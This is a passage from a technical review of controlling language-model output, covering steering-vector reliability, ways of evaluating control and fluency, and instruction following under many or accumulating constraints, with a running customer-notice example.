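Steering can fail on many individual inputs even when it works on average. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, steered Llama 2 7B on 36 sets of two-choice questions, each set about a different behaviour. Steering made the wanted answer more likely on average, but for about a third of the questions it made that answer less likely relative to the other one. This share ranged from 3% to 50% between behaviours.

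They explain the variation geometrically. Averaging works only if the pairs' differences point in roughly the same direction. This is usually measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. The next table compares the provider's calm pairs with three invented pairs for "engaging".

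| Pair | Calm: difference | Cosine with average | Engaging: difference | Cosine with average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 0.89 | (2, 1) | 0.89 |
| 2 | (2, −1) | 0.89 | (−1, 2) | −0.45 |
| 3 | (2, 0) | 1.00 | (0.5, −3) | 0.16 |
| Average | (2, 0) | 0.93 | (0.5, 0) | 0.20 |

Each "engaging" difference is at least as long as the "calm" ones, but they mostly cancel when averaged, and the average points away from the second pair's difference. On a request like that one, steering would make the text less engaging, and steering more strongly would make it worse. "Engaging" might mean humour in one text and urgency in another, and no single direction covers both.

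Braun and colleagues found that behaviours with better agreement between pairs had larger steering effects and fewer questions where steering backfired. A second predictor was how cleanly the positive and negative examples separate along the steering direction. In his thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) measures this as

d′ = |m⁺ − m⁻| / √( (v⁺ + v⁻) / 2 )

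where m⁺ and m⁻ are the average positions of the two groups along that direction, and v⁺ and v⁻ are their variances. If the averages are 2 apart, d′ is 4 when each group has a standard deviation of 0.5, but only 1 when each has a standard deviation of 2. This may be why Bas and Novak found no link between separation and success, since they used the size of the gap without dividing by the spread.

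More training pairs help only up to a point, since the vectors for most behaviours had nearly reached their final direction with about 150 pairs. Adding instructions or solved examples to the pairs made the differences agree much more closely, but the resulting vectors steered about as unreliably as before. Some of that agreement probably came from the shared instruction rather than the behaviour, so agreement is most informative when comparing behaviours whose training pairs have the same form.

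These experiments used one older model and multiple-choice questions, but results have also been unreliable with other methods and models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three other steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families. Many of the models showed no improvement, and some got worse.

### Imitating what a prompt does

Heyman and Vandeputte tried to improve steering by copying the effect of instructions (*Steer Like the LLM*, May 2026). They had a model write a response with an instruction in the prompt, then ran the same response through the model without the instruction and took the difference between the two sets of activations. This difference shows what the instruction did at each token. It was large at some tokens and close to zero at others, whereas ordinary steering applies the same strength at every token.

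Their replacement adjusts the push to each token:

a_new = a + α × max(0, w·a + b) × z

Here z is the steering direction and α the overall strength. The expression w·a + b is a weighted sum of the numbers in the current activation plus a constant. If it is negative, the method does not steer that token. Training uses only responses in which the instruction worked, and it chooses z, w and b either to reproduce the activations that the instruction caused or to make the instructed response more probable.

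Heyman and Vandeputte compared methods on three unwanted traits, including flattery, at the same level of coherence. Across three models, a conventional average-difference vector at one layer scored 29 to 35 out of 100, and an instruction scored 72 to 96. The new method, which varies its push on the activations by token, scored 84 to 96 when applied at every layer and beat the instruction on each model, though not always by much. Varying the push explains only part of this gain. A constant push trained the same way at every layer did about as well, although the varied push was clearly better at a single layer.

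They also tested format constraints from IFEval. The table shows how often each method met these constraints and includes an earlier average-difference method by Stolfo and colleagues for comparison.

| Model | Earlier steering | New steering, all layers | Instruction | Instruction plus new steering, one layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 29.0% | 69.0% | 72.5% | 89.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 39.1% | 68.7% | 66.8% | 83.2% |
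| Mistral-7B | 19.8% | 61.1% | 61.8% | 85.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.8% | 71.9% | 85.7% | 93.1% |

Much of steering's earlier disadvantage therefore came from how the vectors were computed. But the new method needs more training than a simple average, and it can learn only from instructions that the model already follows at least some of the time. It also can't take a number as input, so one vector for "include several sections" can't distinguish two sections from three. Using both methods together gave the best results on all four models but lowered coherence by 0.2 to 6 points out of 100.

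### What a vector offers that an instruction does not

A developer can set the strength of a steering vector to any value, but can only adjust an instruction with words such as "slightly" or "very". The vector also takes up no room in the prompt, which may matter if a model has to keep the same manner through a very long conversation. Researchers can use steering to test causes. If pushing activations along a direction changes the behaviour, the direction plays some part in producing it. Researchers cannot establish this with a classifier that only reads activations.

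For the customer notice, the provider should keep the word limit, the required phrases and the closing question in the instruction. If the notices still sound alarming and the provider runs an open-weight model, whose activations it can access, it could also add a weak steering vector for calm. It should first check that its training pairs give similar activation differences, then rerun every test at each strength, because a vector that improves the tone may also make the model leave out the £2 credit.

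## Measuring control and quality, and how the methods compare

To choose between two ways of controlling a model, the internet provider needs to know how often the model does what was asked under each one, and how well it writes. Researchers measure control with classifiers, programs, LLM judges or human raters, and they mostly measure quality with statistics computed from the text. All of these measurements contain errors, which can be larger than the differences between the control methods.

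### Attribute classifiers

Control effectiveness is the share of outputs that show the requested attribute. Researchers usually use a classifier to detect sentiment or topic. In *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, Lorandi and Belz (2025) give the example of three papers on sentiment control that each used a different classifier and different prompts, so readers can't tell from the published scores which method works best.

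A sentiment classifier based on the model T5 labelled 95.2% of Yelp reviews correctly, compared with 90.5% for one based on DistilBERT and 85.7% for one based on DeBERTa. Nearly all of the DeBERTa classifier's errors were positive reviews that it failed to recognise. It identified only 72.9% of the positive reviews, but it labelled only about 1.5% of the negative ones as positive.

Errors like these distort a score in a predictable way. Let t be the true share of texts with the attribute, h the share of those that the classifier recognises, and f the share of other texts that it wrongly accepts. Then

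measured share = t × h + (1 − t) × f

and so

t = (measured share − f) / (h − f)

If a system is asked for positive text and the DeBERTa classifier accepts 60% of its outputs, the true share of positive outputs is about (0.60 − 0.015) / (0.729 − 0.015) = 82%. A system whose outputs were all positive would score only 73%. This correction assumes the classifier has the same error rates on the system's text as on the reviews, which may be wrong. *Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era* (Ashok and Póczos, 2024) notes that researchers often train sentiment classifiers on film reviews and then apply them to text that resembles news or chat.

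The choice of classifier can also change which method scores higher. GeDi, which compares two opposed predictions during decoding, scored 97.6% for sentiment control with the T5 classifier and 81.0% with the DeBERTa one. Prior CTG, which fine-tunes short sequences of numbers placed before the text to steer it toward an attribute, scored between 92% and 93% with all three classifiers. Prior CTG therefore had the higher average across the three, 92.6% to 91.2%, but GeDi led by 97.4% to 92.4% when each text was labeled by a vote of the classifiers.

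A classifier that helped to train or steer a system is particularly unreliable for scoring it, because the system may have learned to exploit the classifier's mistakes. Ashok and Póczos tried to include more than one dataset for each type of constraint in ConGenBench, the collection of test data they released with their study. Researchers can then train one classifier to guide the model and another to score its output.

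### IFEval, IFBench and other program checks

Programs make far fewer mistakes than classifiers when checking anything that can be counted or matched, but a test made of such checks can become less useful as models overfit to it. Most models have overfitted to IFEval's 25 kinds of constraint. IFBench has 300 prompts and new kinds of constraint, such as writing two statements for every question. To keep the test out of training data, Pyatkin and colleagues took the requests from an unreleased part of WildChat, and people checked that each constraint suited its request.

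Both tests have a strict and a loose score. The strict score is based on the output exactly as the model wrote it. The loose score also counts an output that passes after removing the first or last line or some formatting marks, such as the asterisks that make text bold. A customer notice that opens with "Here is the notice you asked for:" might fail the strict check and pass the loose one. The provider needs the strict score if its software sends the text straight to customers.

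Testing only one prompt per task can also hide how sensitive a model is to changes in the prompt. Dong and colleagues measure this with reliable@k, the share of tasks for which a model passes all k versions of the prompt. With ten versions, the smallest Qwen3 model scored 61.8% lower than it did on IFEval. Rankings changed too, with Gemma 3 27B placing 17th on IFEval but seventh on reliable@10. Running the same prompt ten times would measure only how much a model's answers vary by chance.

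A program check also covers only what it was written to test, so one-word answers earned full credit in the training experiments by Yoon and colleagues.

### LLM judges

Su and colleagues tested checkers on 820 outputs, and their results also show how far an LLM judge can distort a pass rate. People found that 391 of the outputs followed their instructions, a true pass rate of 47.7%. The table gives the rate each checker would have reported, with GPT-4.1 as the model throughout.

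| Checker | Bad outputs approved | Good outputs rejected | Reported pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain judge | 347 | 2 | 89.8% |
| Judge with an optimised step-by-step prompt | 41 | 173 | 31.6% |
| Three judges in debate | 117 | 60 | 54.6% |
| NSVIF, with programs for countable constraints | 23 | 18 | 48.3% |

Changing the prompt while keeping the same model and texts moved the result from 90% to 32%. NSVIF's figure is close to the true value partly because its two kinds of error nearly cancel.

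Using one judge for every system does not solve the problem. If the judge's error rates are the same for two systems, it ranks them correctly on average, but it multiplies the gap between them by h − f. For the plain judge, h is 0.995 and f is 0.81, so a true difference of 20 percentage points would appear as less than 4. The ranking can also be wrong if the judge is more lenient towards one system's style.

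### Human raters

Human ratings are the usual standard for tone and quality, but they are noisy. Ashok and Póczos had three paid workers rate each text from 1 to 10. They accepted only workers with long, nearly perfect records and rejected work from anyone who gave an implausible answer to an easy test question.

Even so, the ratings covered a narrow range. On a ten-point scale for being non-toxic, the base model Mistral 7B averaged 6.48 when it continued a prompt without any control, and a human writer averaged 7.92, a gap of 1.44 points. The average standard deviation was 0.43, so a difference of 0.06 between two methods is too small to show that one is better.

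Asking raters which of two texts is better avoids the problem that people use rating scales differently. Liu and colleagues had raters compare 960 pairs of texts to evaluate DExperts, the decoding method with an expert and an anti-expert. Raters chose DExperts as less toxic 10% more often than plain GPT-2. This difference seems modest, given that DExperts had cut the chance of toxic text from 0.520 to 0.128.

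The automatic figure, however, is the chance that at least one of 25 continuations is toxic. If every continuation carried the same independent risk q, then

1 − (1 − q)²⁵ = 0.520

which gives q = 2.9% for GPT-2, and the same calculation gives 0.5% for DExperts. The real risk varies between prompts, so these are rough figures, but they explain why raters who saw one continuation from each model often had little to choose between. A developer with millions of users has good reason to care about the worst of 25. Someone who wants to know how a typical text reads should look at the single-text figure.

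### Perplexity, SLOR and Distinct-n

Researchers often estimate fluency by the perplexity of a text under a separate language model. For a text S of |S| tokens, this is

PPL(S) = exp( −(1/|S|) × ln p(S) )

where p(S) is the probability that the separate model gives to the text. Rare words raise perplexity even in good writing, so Lorandi and Belz also used the syntactic log-odds ratio (SLOR):

SLOR(S) = (1/|S|) × ( ln p(S) − ln u(S) )

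Here u(S) is the product of the probabilities of the tokens taken one at a time, without any context. SLOR therefore measures how much more predictable the words are in this sentence than they would be on their own, and higher is better. These invented figures show how the two can disagree:

| Sentence | Average ln p per token | Average ln u per token | Perplexity | SLOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She plays the trumpet. | −3 | −8 | 20 | 5 |
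| She plays the flugelhorn. | −5 | −11 | 148 | 6 |

Perplexity favours the trumpet because the word is common. SLOR favours the flugelhorn because the context did more to make the word likely.

In the study by Lorandi and Belz, perplexity and SLOR ranked most systems almost identically until the two instruction-tuned models were included. Falcon 40B, given a plain instruction, came eleventh for perplexity in the sentiment test, with an average of 1,911, but fifth for SLOR. Lorandi and Belz suggest that perplexity penalises good but unusual text. A few strange outputs could also be responsible, because perplexity is an exponential and its average is sensitive to extremes. If 99 texts have a perplexity of 20 and one has 100,000, the average is about 1,020 but the median is still 20, so a median would be safer.

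SLOR also has a serious weakness in that a text can score extremely well by repeating an uncommon phrase, because repetition makes words very predictable from context. CTRL had the best perplexity and SLOR of any system in the topic test, but only 8.5% of its three-word sequences were distinct, compared with 59% to 89% for the other systems. Lorandi and Belz take the high SLOR as a sign that CTRL's text stayed fluent, but it could equally be a result of repetition.

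Distinct-n, the measure that revealed this, is the number of different n-word sequences in a text divided by the total number of n-word sequences. "The service will stop and the service will return" has nine words, six of them different, so its Distinct-1 is 0.67. It has eight pairs of neighbouring words, six of them different, so its Distinct-2 is 0.75. A random list of different words would score 1, so the measure is useful for detecting repetition but not for judging quality.

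Distinct-n also falls as the amount of text grows, because common words recur. BOLT, a system that learns small adjustments to the token scores, had by far the highest Distinct-1 in the keyword test, at 40.5%. But it was so slow that Lorandi and Belz ran it on only 35 prompts, while the other systems had thousands. Part of its lead probably comes from this smaller sample. Length limits also differed, from 20 tokens for some systems to 256 for CTRL.

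Perplexities from different papers are also hard to compare. On toxicity prompts, plain GPT-2 had a perplexity of 25.45 in the DExperts paper and 11.3 in the Quark paper.

### Averages that hide failures

If someone asks for a positive text about sport, a text with the right topic but the wrong sentiment is a failure. Researchers have tended to report the average of the success rates for sentiment and topic, which can be misleading. In the test by Lorandi and Belz, Multi CTG, another system that fine-tunes GPT-2, got the sentiment right 50.1% of the time and the topic right 24.9% of the time, for an average of 37.5%. It got both right only 12.5% of the time.

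Those results are almost exactly what guessing would produce. With two sentiments and four topics, a system that ignored the request would get the sentiment right half the time, the topic a quarter of the time, and both one time in eight. Chance alone therefore explains the average of 37.5%, which looks like partial control.

If a system meets one constraint with probability a and another with probability b, the probability that it meets both can be anywhere from a + b − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) to the smaller of a and b. For example, two systems might each meet each constraint half the time, but one meets both constraints in half of its texts and neither in the rest, while the other meets exactly one in every text. Both systems average 50% across the constraints, but their task pass rates, which count only texts that meet every constraint, are 50% and 0%.

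Keyword scores have the same weakness. BOLT included at least one of four required words 99% of the time but all four only 26.7% of the time. A score that combined these rates with partial matches came to 64.1%.

### Prompting against decoding methods in 2024

Ashok and Póczos asked whether methods designed for base models still help when the model can follow instructions. They used 7-billion-parameter models and 50 prompts per task, except for the topic task, which had 20. Human raters scored the results. The table shows the average ratings for Mistral Instruct and for human-written texts, all by the study's first author.

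| Requested property | Plain instruction | FUDGE | NeuroLogic | Human writer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-toxic | 7.86 | 7.35 | 7.48 | 7.92 |
| Positive | 8.11 | 7.49 | 7.53 | 8.04 |
| About world news | 7.89 | 7.14 | 7.21 | 7.84 |
| Sensationalist | 7.20 | 7.18 | 6.93 | 7.24 |
| Exciting | 7.53 | 6.97 | 7.03 | 7.44 |

This version of NeuroLogic writes a short continuation for each candidate token and scores that. The plain instruction did better than FUDGE and NeuroLogic on every row, although its lead over FUDGE on sensationalism is too small to matter. The instructions involved no prompt engineering. One just told the model to continue the text and make the output non-toxic. Ironic stories were harder, and the plain instruction scored 7.65 against the human writer's 7.91. FUDGE took 14 hours to write five of these stories, so Ashok and Póczos left the decoding methods out of that comparison.

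The human writer's ratings are a rough reference point, not the limit of human ability. The decoding methods might also have performed better with other settings, because the first author chose their settings by reading five sample outputs for each combination on the sentiment task alone.

Programs checked the structural constraints, and here the instruction did much worse. These are the success rates on one of the five sets of prompts:

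| Constraint | Plain instruction | NeuroLogic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 words | 72% | 5% |
| Exactly 5 words | 12% | 3% |
| Exactly 10 words | 14% | 9% |
| Exactly 1 sentence | 88% | 50% |
| Exactly 2 sentences | 92% | 100% |
| Exactly 3 sentences | 88% | 96% |
| Exactly 2 verbs | 0% | 0% |
| No pronouns | 100% | 100% |

Prompting did better than NeuroLogic on word counts, but both did far worse than people, who can meet such constraints almost every time, according to Ashok and Póczos. The prompt's wording may have lowered the model's accuracy somewhat, since the template asked for "between" a lower and an upper number even when the two were the same.

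The last two rows look suspicious. No method produced exactly two verbs, or exactly one noun, on any of the five sets of prompts. Yet every method avoided pronouns at least 94% of the time, even though it is hard to write stories about people without "he", "she" or "they". This includes a method that only chose among ordinary drafts and gave the model no instruction. A checking program that missed most parts of speech would produce this pattern, so the 0% for verbs is weak evidence that the model failed.

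### Twelve systems under equal conditions

Lorandi and Belz seem to have reached the opposite conclusion. They ran twelve systems on the same four sets of prompts with the same three random seeds, and scored them with the same classifiers. Two were instruction-tuned models from 2023, LLaMA 2 70B and Falcon 40B. The table leaves out their results with solved examples in the prompt, which were mostly worse.

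| System | Sentiment | Topic | All four keywords | Sentiment and topic together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG | 92.6% | 84.3% | | 53.9% |
| DisCup | 91.5% | | | |
| GeDi | 91.2% | 84.0% | | |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 90.7% | 55.6% | 27.6% | 48.4% |
| Falcon 40B | 79.8% | 45.9% | 28.8% | 29.3% |
| PPLM | 73.8% | 72.1% | | 51.9% |
| BOLT | 63.6% | | 26.7% | |
| CAT-PAW | 61.1% | 62.0% | | |
| DExperts | 50.4% | | | |
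| CTRL | | 40.6% | | |
| C BART | | | 100% | |
| Multi CTG | | | | 12.5% |

A specialised system won each test in the paper's table, but LLaMA 2 beat four of the seven specialised systems on sentiment and was within two points of the leader. The table therefore doesn't fully support the paper's conclusion that specialised systems consistently outperform general-purpose models. It also puts Prior CTG ahead of PPLM at controlling sentiment and topic together, although the text says PPLM did best. That comparison already favours PPLM, because PPLM and CAT-PAW had settings for only one of the four topics, science and technology, which was the easiest for every system.

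C BART's perfect keyword score is the clearest win. It was built for this task, and inserts and replaces words in a text until the keywords are in place. The tradeoff was lower fluency, with a SLOR score of 9.7 against 13.2 for LLaMA 2.

The specialised systems are also much smaller. Prior CTG needs about 6.6 GB of memory and C BART 2.1 GB, compared with 138 GB for LLaMA 2. Speed varies more. In the sentiment test, Prior CTG took about a third of a second per text, LLaMA 2 about two seconds and PPLM 37 seconds.

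The result for DExperts almost certainly comes from a mistake in the set-up. Lorandi and Belz list its steering strength, α, as 0 instead of the 3.2 that Liu and colleagues used for sentiment. At 0, its two helper models have no effect on the token probabilities. Liu and colleagues also found that 50.02% of unsteered GPT-2's continuations of neutral prompts were positive, about the same as the re-test found for DExperts. Multi CTG's chance-level scores could have a similar cause, although nothing in its listed settings suggests this.

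Lorandi and Belz's main message is that systems often do worse than their developers first reported. They could compare eight results, from six of the twelve systems, with those in the original papers, and five were lower. Sentiment control fell from 99.7% to 91.6% for Prior CTG and from 80.1% to 64.9% for BOLT, while all the results for PPLM and CAT-PAW went up. The correlation between the old and new scores was only 0.31, but it rises to 0.74 without DExperts, whose score fell from 95.4% to 50.5%. Published scores are still unreliable, though less so than this comparison suggests.

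### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Only DExperts was in both studies, and it was apparently switched off in the later one. The 2024 comparison did not include Prior CTG, GeDi and C BART, the systems that beat LLaMA 2 most clearly, and the later one did not include FUDGE and NeuroLogic. Ashok and Póczos applied several methods to the same instruction-tuned model, while Lorandi and Belz compared complete systems built on different models.

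On sentiment, the results are compatible. LLaMA 2's 90.7% is so close to Prior CTG's 92.6% that the choice of classifier could reverse the order. Prior CTG's lead doesn't seem to be explained by the DeBERTa classifier, even though it came from that system's developers. It gave Prior CTG about the same sentiment score as the other two classifiers did, and a lower topic score than either. It did give GeDi a lower sentiment score than they did.

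The studies disagree most about topic control, and differences in how they defined the task probably explain much of the gap. The three topic classifiers were trained on AG News, a collection of news stories labeled World, Sports, Business or Science/Technology. Prior CTG and GeDi have these categories as built-in settings. LLaMA 2 received only an instruction to write a text with a "World" topic, which doesn't make clear that World means international news. In the 2024 study, the instruction asked for text about world events, and people rather than AG News classifiers judged whether the output followed it.

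The keyword instruction was also vague, because it didn't specify that all the "keywords" had to appear in the text. When Lorandi and Belz added solved examples, they used the same sentences for several attributes. A sentence about the cooling of the Moon's interior served as an example of positive sentiment, science and keywords. It isn't obviously positive, which may be why the examples did not help. LLaMA 2 might have done better with an instruction like the provider's "Include the exact phrases", but nobody tested this.

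The studies do agree that instruction-tuned models of that period were better at adopting a tone than at meeting precise requirements. Sun, Tian and colleagues (2023) had already concluded in *Evaluating Large Language Models on Controlled Generation Tasks* that large models struggled with fine-grained hard constraints.

### Where current models stand

Neither study can show how specialised systems compare with current models, because every instruction-tuned model they tested dates from 2023. Scores on program-checked tests have risen a lot since then. LLM Stats, a website that collects benchmark results, listed 64 models on IFEval in June 2026, with Qwen3.5-27B first at 95.0%. GPT-5 had already reached 95.9% in 2025. Those two scores differ by about five prompts out of 541, so IFEval can no longer distinguish between good models.

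IFBench can still distinguish between leading models to some extent. In 2025, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50%. By mid-2026, the highest scores measured by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, were 83.3% for Grok 4.3 and 82.9% for both Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3. These three are effectively tied, because the margin of error with 300 prompts is about four points. Ai2, the institute that created IFBench, reports that most tests in Artificial Analysis's main index stop being useful within about six months, but that IFBench has lasted longer because new leading models do not always do well on it.

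These scores predate the latest releases and cover only what a program can check. Based on them, a current model would probably include four keywords far more often than LLaMA 2 did, but they provide no evidence about tone. Exact lengths may also remain difficult without reasoning, as they were in the 2026 wording experiments by Zhan and colleagues. Steering vectors do have a recent comparison in RealControlBench, where plain instructions did better on most constraints.

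### A fair test

The internet provider can learn more from its own test than from any of these rankings. For example, it could test whether a small fine-tuned model writes customer notices as well as a large model with a good instruction.

1. Collect several hundred requests that nobody used to train either model or to adjust its prompt. With 50 notices and a pass rate of 80%, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points, and with 400 it is about 4. Include close variants, such as different dates, wordings and length ranges.
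2. Give both methods the same facts, the same maximum length and the same number of drafts, and spend similar effort on tuning each. Add a baseline with no control, to see how often the model meets the constraints anyway. When testing a decoding or steering method, also run a plain instruction on the same model.
3. Confirm that the control is working before collecting results. Setting its strength to zero should change the output, and setting it to the published value should roughly reproduce a published result. Scores at the level of chance are a reason to look for a bug.
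4. Try every checking program on texts with known answers. For the notice, these should include drafts of 79, 80, 100 and 101 words.
5. Judge tone with at least two classifiers or LLM judges that played no part in training or steering. Have people label about 100 drafts from each method without knowing which method wrote them, and use the labels to estimate h and f for each method separately.
6. Count a notice as a pass only if it meets every constraint, and compare the methods request by request. If the large model alone passes on 15 requests and the small model alone on 5, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time.
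7. Measure quality separately. Show people the request without its constraints, along with one notice from each method in random order, and ask which is the better answer. Use SLOR and Distinct-n only to find texts worth reading, such as those with a very high SLOR and very few distinct phrases.
8. Record the time, memory and number of drafts needed for each notice that passes. If the small model passes slightly less often but costs a tenth as much, the provider could draw several drafts from it and still save money, as long as its failures are not all on the same requests.

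## What happens when instructions are many or conflict

The customer notice has only four constraints, but a company's full style guide may have dozens. A model that meets each constraint almost every time will still often miss at least one. If it meets each of n constraints independently with probability p, it meets all of them with probability pⁿ. With 70 constraints and p at 99%, that is 0.99⁷⁰, or about 49%.

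| Chance of meeting each constraint | All of 4 | All of 10 | All of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.6% | 99.0% | 93.2% |
| 99% | 96.1% | 90.4% | 49.5% |
| 95% | 81.5% | 59.9% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 65.6% | 34.9% | 0.06% |

To get nine texts in ten right with 70 constraints, a model would have to meet each constraint 99.85% of the time.

When constraints are not independent, the joint rate can be above or below pⁿ. It is above pⁿ when successes tend to occur together, which they often do because some topics are easy to write about under any rules and because one habit can satisfy several rules. For example, a model that writes short, plain sentences will probably meet limits on both sentence length and reading level. The joint rate falls below pⁿ when constraints make each other harder to meet. Each phrase that the notice must include uses up some of its 100 words, so ten required phrases would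 be much harder to fit than two. If two constraints contradict each other, the joint rate is zero, however easy each one is alone.

### Seventy-five constraints in one prompt

In *ULTRABENCH*, Yun, Peng and Shang (2025) tested models on prompts that each had about 75 hard constraints and five soft ones. They took texts from web pages and listed properties each one already had, such as its number of sentences and the names in it. They then edited the texts to add more properties, such as headings, and ran a program to confirm that each text met all its hard constraints, so every prompt has at least one valid answer.

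When given the whole list at once, seven models met between 70.2% (Qwen3-8B) and 80.3% (GPT-4.1) of the hard constraints on average, and none met every hard constraint in any text. If a model had an independent 80.3% chance of meeting each constraint, it would meet them all only about seven times in a hundred million attempts, so the score of zero adds nothing to the information in the average.

After fine-tuning on similar examples, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model met 75.9% of the hard constraints on average, and met all of them in 0.78% of texts, or about ten. If meeting one constraint were independent of meeting the others, it would have met all of them in roughly one text in a billion. Its successes must therefore have clustered heavily in certain texts. The same training lowered the share of soft constraints it met from 83.0% to 58.5%.

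A case study by Yun and colleagues describes competing constraints. The prompt asked for certain words a set number of times and also set quotas for individual letters. Each time the model repeated "glutine" to meet one requirement, it used up letters that another requirement limited.

The way the prompt presented the constraints also affected scores. Grouping them by kind raised every model's score, including GPT-4.1's from 80.3% to 84.3%. Spreading them over two or three turns usually lowered scores. With three turns, the 8-billion-parameter Tülu model's score fell from 72.2% to 53.0%. When Yun and colleagues shuffled the order of the constraints, three small models did better on those near the end of the prompt, by a few percentage points at most.

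The models also failed differently. When GPT-4.1 failed, it had usually tried to meet the constraint but got it wrong, for example by writing the wrong number of bullet points. The small Llama model more often left the constraint out, especially over several turns. GPT-4.1 met 92.2% of the constraints on linguistic style, but only 67.1% of those on structure and 69.2% of those on how often something should appear. A company with a long style guide could therefore use ordinary software to add the fixed parts, such as headings and standard sentences, so that the model has fewer instructions to follow.

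### Constraints that arrive during a conversation

People often add requirements as they go. *COMPLEXIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 1,245 conversations of four to ten user turns, in which the user states one to three constraints from IFBench. The model writes only the final response, and a program checks whether it meets every constraint. Xu and colleagues kept a conversation only if GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 had produced a fully correct final response within eight attempts.

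The best of 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, met every constraint on 48.4% of these tasks, and the average was 25.1%. By the time the benchmark appeared in November 2026, newer models had replaced the leading ones it tested, so the best current scores are probably higher. The effect of adding constraints may last longer than the scores:

| Constraints in the task | Average task pass rate | Prediction if independent |
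|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.4% | |
| 2 | 20.5% | 16.1% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 6.4% |

The prediction uses 40.1%, the highest average rate at which the models met individual constraints in tasks of any size. The real pass rates are still higher than predicted, which again suggests that successes cluster. Averaging over strong and weak models explains part of the difference. If one model meets constraints 60% of the time and another 20%, their average is 40%, but their average chance of meeting two independent constraints is 20%, not the 16% calculated from that average.

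The same pattern appears within single models, though. With three constraints, most models kept about a third of their single-constraint pass rate, whether they started at 16% or 41%, and the two Gemini models kept about half. If meeting each constraint were independent of meeting the others, a model that starts at 16% would keep less than 3% of that rate. The filter probably contributes to the difference, because it removes combinations of constraints that are very hard to satisfy together.

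Reasoning before answering improved scores more than increasing model size did. It raised Qwen3.5 27B's score from 22.3% to 37.6%, while going from 4 to 27 billion parameters without reasoning added only about 7 points. Reasoning also lengthened responses from about 700 tokens to more than 5,000. In the main comparison, most of the open-weight models ran without reasoning and the proprietary ones ran with it, so the ranking makes the difference between the two groups look larger than it is.

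Xu and colleagues also made 1,471 tasks with softer requirements, such as keeping a persona, and had three LLM judges assess the responses. The models met 90.6% of the individual requirements, but tasks averaged 6.8 requirements each, and task pass rates ranged from 53.0% to 76.5%. The average pass rate was 75.7% for tasks with one to three requirements and 28.3% for those with 15 to 20.

Changing the judge moved a model's score by 5 to 9 points but hardly changed the ranking. The same performance may therefore score 70% with one judge and 76% with another. Claude Opus 4.6 came first on these tasks, but it had also written them, and the filter kept only those the model could solve. It was also one of the three judges, and the most lenient for 12 of the 14 models. Its lead is therefore weaker evidence than Gemini's lead on the tasks that programs checked.

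### Whether models forget

Xu and colleagues found no effect of conversation length between four and ten turns. The models met constraints from the opening message as often as those from the last one. The researchers concluded that the difficulty is in meeting several constraints at once rather than remembering them.

In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) found that models' compliance with constraints declined steadily over 50-turn conversations. They took constraints from real chats, such as "Don't use any pronouns", and removed those that models tend to meet without being asked. A simulated user asked a new question at every turn, and an LLM judge checked each answer against all the constraints in force.

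Averaged over 11 models, accuracy fell by 26% between the first and last turns with a single constraint, and by 38% with three constraints from the start. It fell by 63% when the user began with one constraint and added two more later, partly because there were more constraints by the end. But once all three applied, accuracy was also lower than in conversations that had started with three, so constraints seem to be harder to follow when they are added gradually.

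Truncation could explain some of this. When a conversation outgrew a model's context length, the test dropped the earliest text, which might include the constraint. But truncation doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because accuracy still fell by 27% in conversations where the user kept adding or replacing constraints at random, even though every constraint in force had appeared within the previous 15 turns.

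The difference in length between the two benchmarks can't fully explain their disagreement either. In one version of SEQUOR, the user replaced the constraint every ten turns. Accuracy returned to its first-turn level at each replacement and then fell again, often faster than before. Accuracy therefore declined within ten turns, the same range in which Xu and colleagues found no decline.

A more likely reason is who wrote the earlier answers. In COMPLEXIF, a strong model wrote them in advance, and the model under test adds only the last one. In SEQUOR, each model continues from its own answers. If it uses a pronoun at turn 12, that answer stays in the conversation, and the model may copy it. Nobody has tested this directly, but a researcher could by giving the SEQUOR models a stronger model's earlier answers. SEQUOR also tested mostly smaller models. The best of them, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite,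 lost at most 12% in the easier versions, but 25% with three constraints from the start and 40% when the user added them gradually.

The absolute scores in SEQUOR are probably too low. In a check on answers of known quality, the judge rejected or failed to classify 11.7% of those that met their constraint. If such errors are independent, an answer that meets three constraints would pass only 69% of the time. These errors affect the first turn as well as the last, so they can't by themselves explain the decline.

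The recovery after each replacement suggests that restating the current rules might help in a long conversation, although Canaverde and colleagues did not test repeating the same constraint. The internet provider can avoid the problem by starting a new conversation for each notice.

### Overshoot and side effects

A model can also do what the user asked but change something else. A manager who asks for a calmer notice may get one that is also longer and more formal. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, measure this by scoring a text from 0 to 1 on each of reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length.

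Every text is then a point in a space with four dimensions. Let z₀ be the original text, z* the text that the user wants and ẑ the text that the model writes. The total error is the distance between z* and ẑ. It has a part along the direction of the requested change and a part at right angles to it:

miscalibration = (error along the requested direction) / ‖z* − z₀‖

side effects = (error at right angles to it) / ‖ẑ − z₀‖

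Miscalibration is the amount by which the model overshoots or undershoots the change the user requested, as a fraction of that requested change. The second measure is the fraction of the actual change that went in a direction the user didn't request.

Suppose a text scores 0.3 for difficulty and 0.4 for formality. The user wants a difficulty of 0.7 and no change in formality, but the model's rewrite scores 0.6 for difficulty and 0.7 for formality. Difficulty rose by 0.1 less than the requested 0.4, so miscalibration is 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25. Both scores rose by 0.3, which is a straight-line distance of 0.42, so the side-effect score is 0.3 / 0.42 = 0.71.

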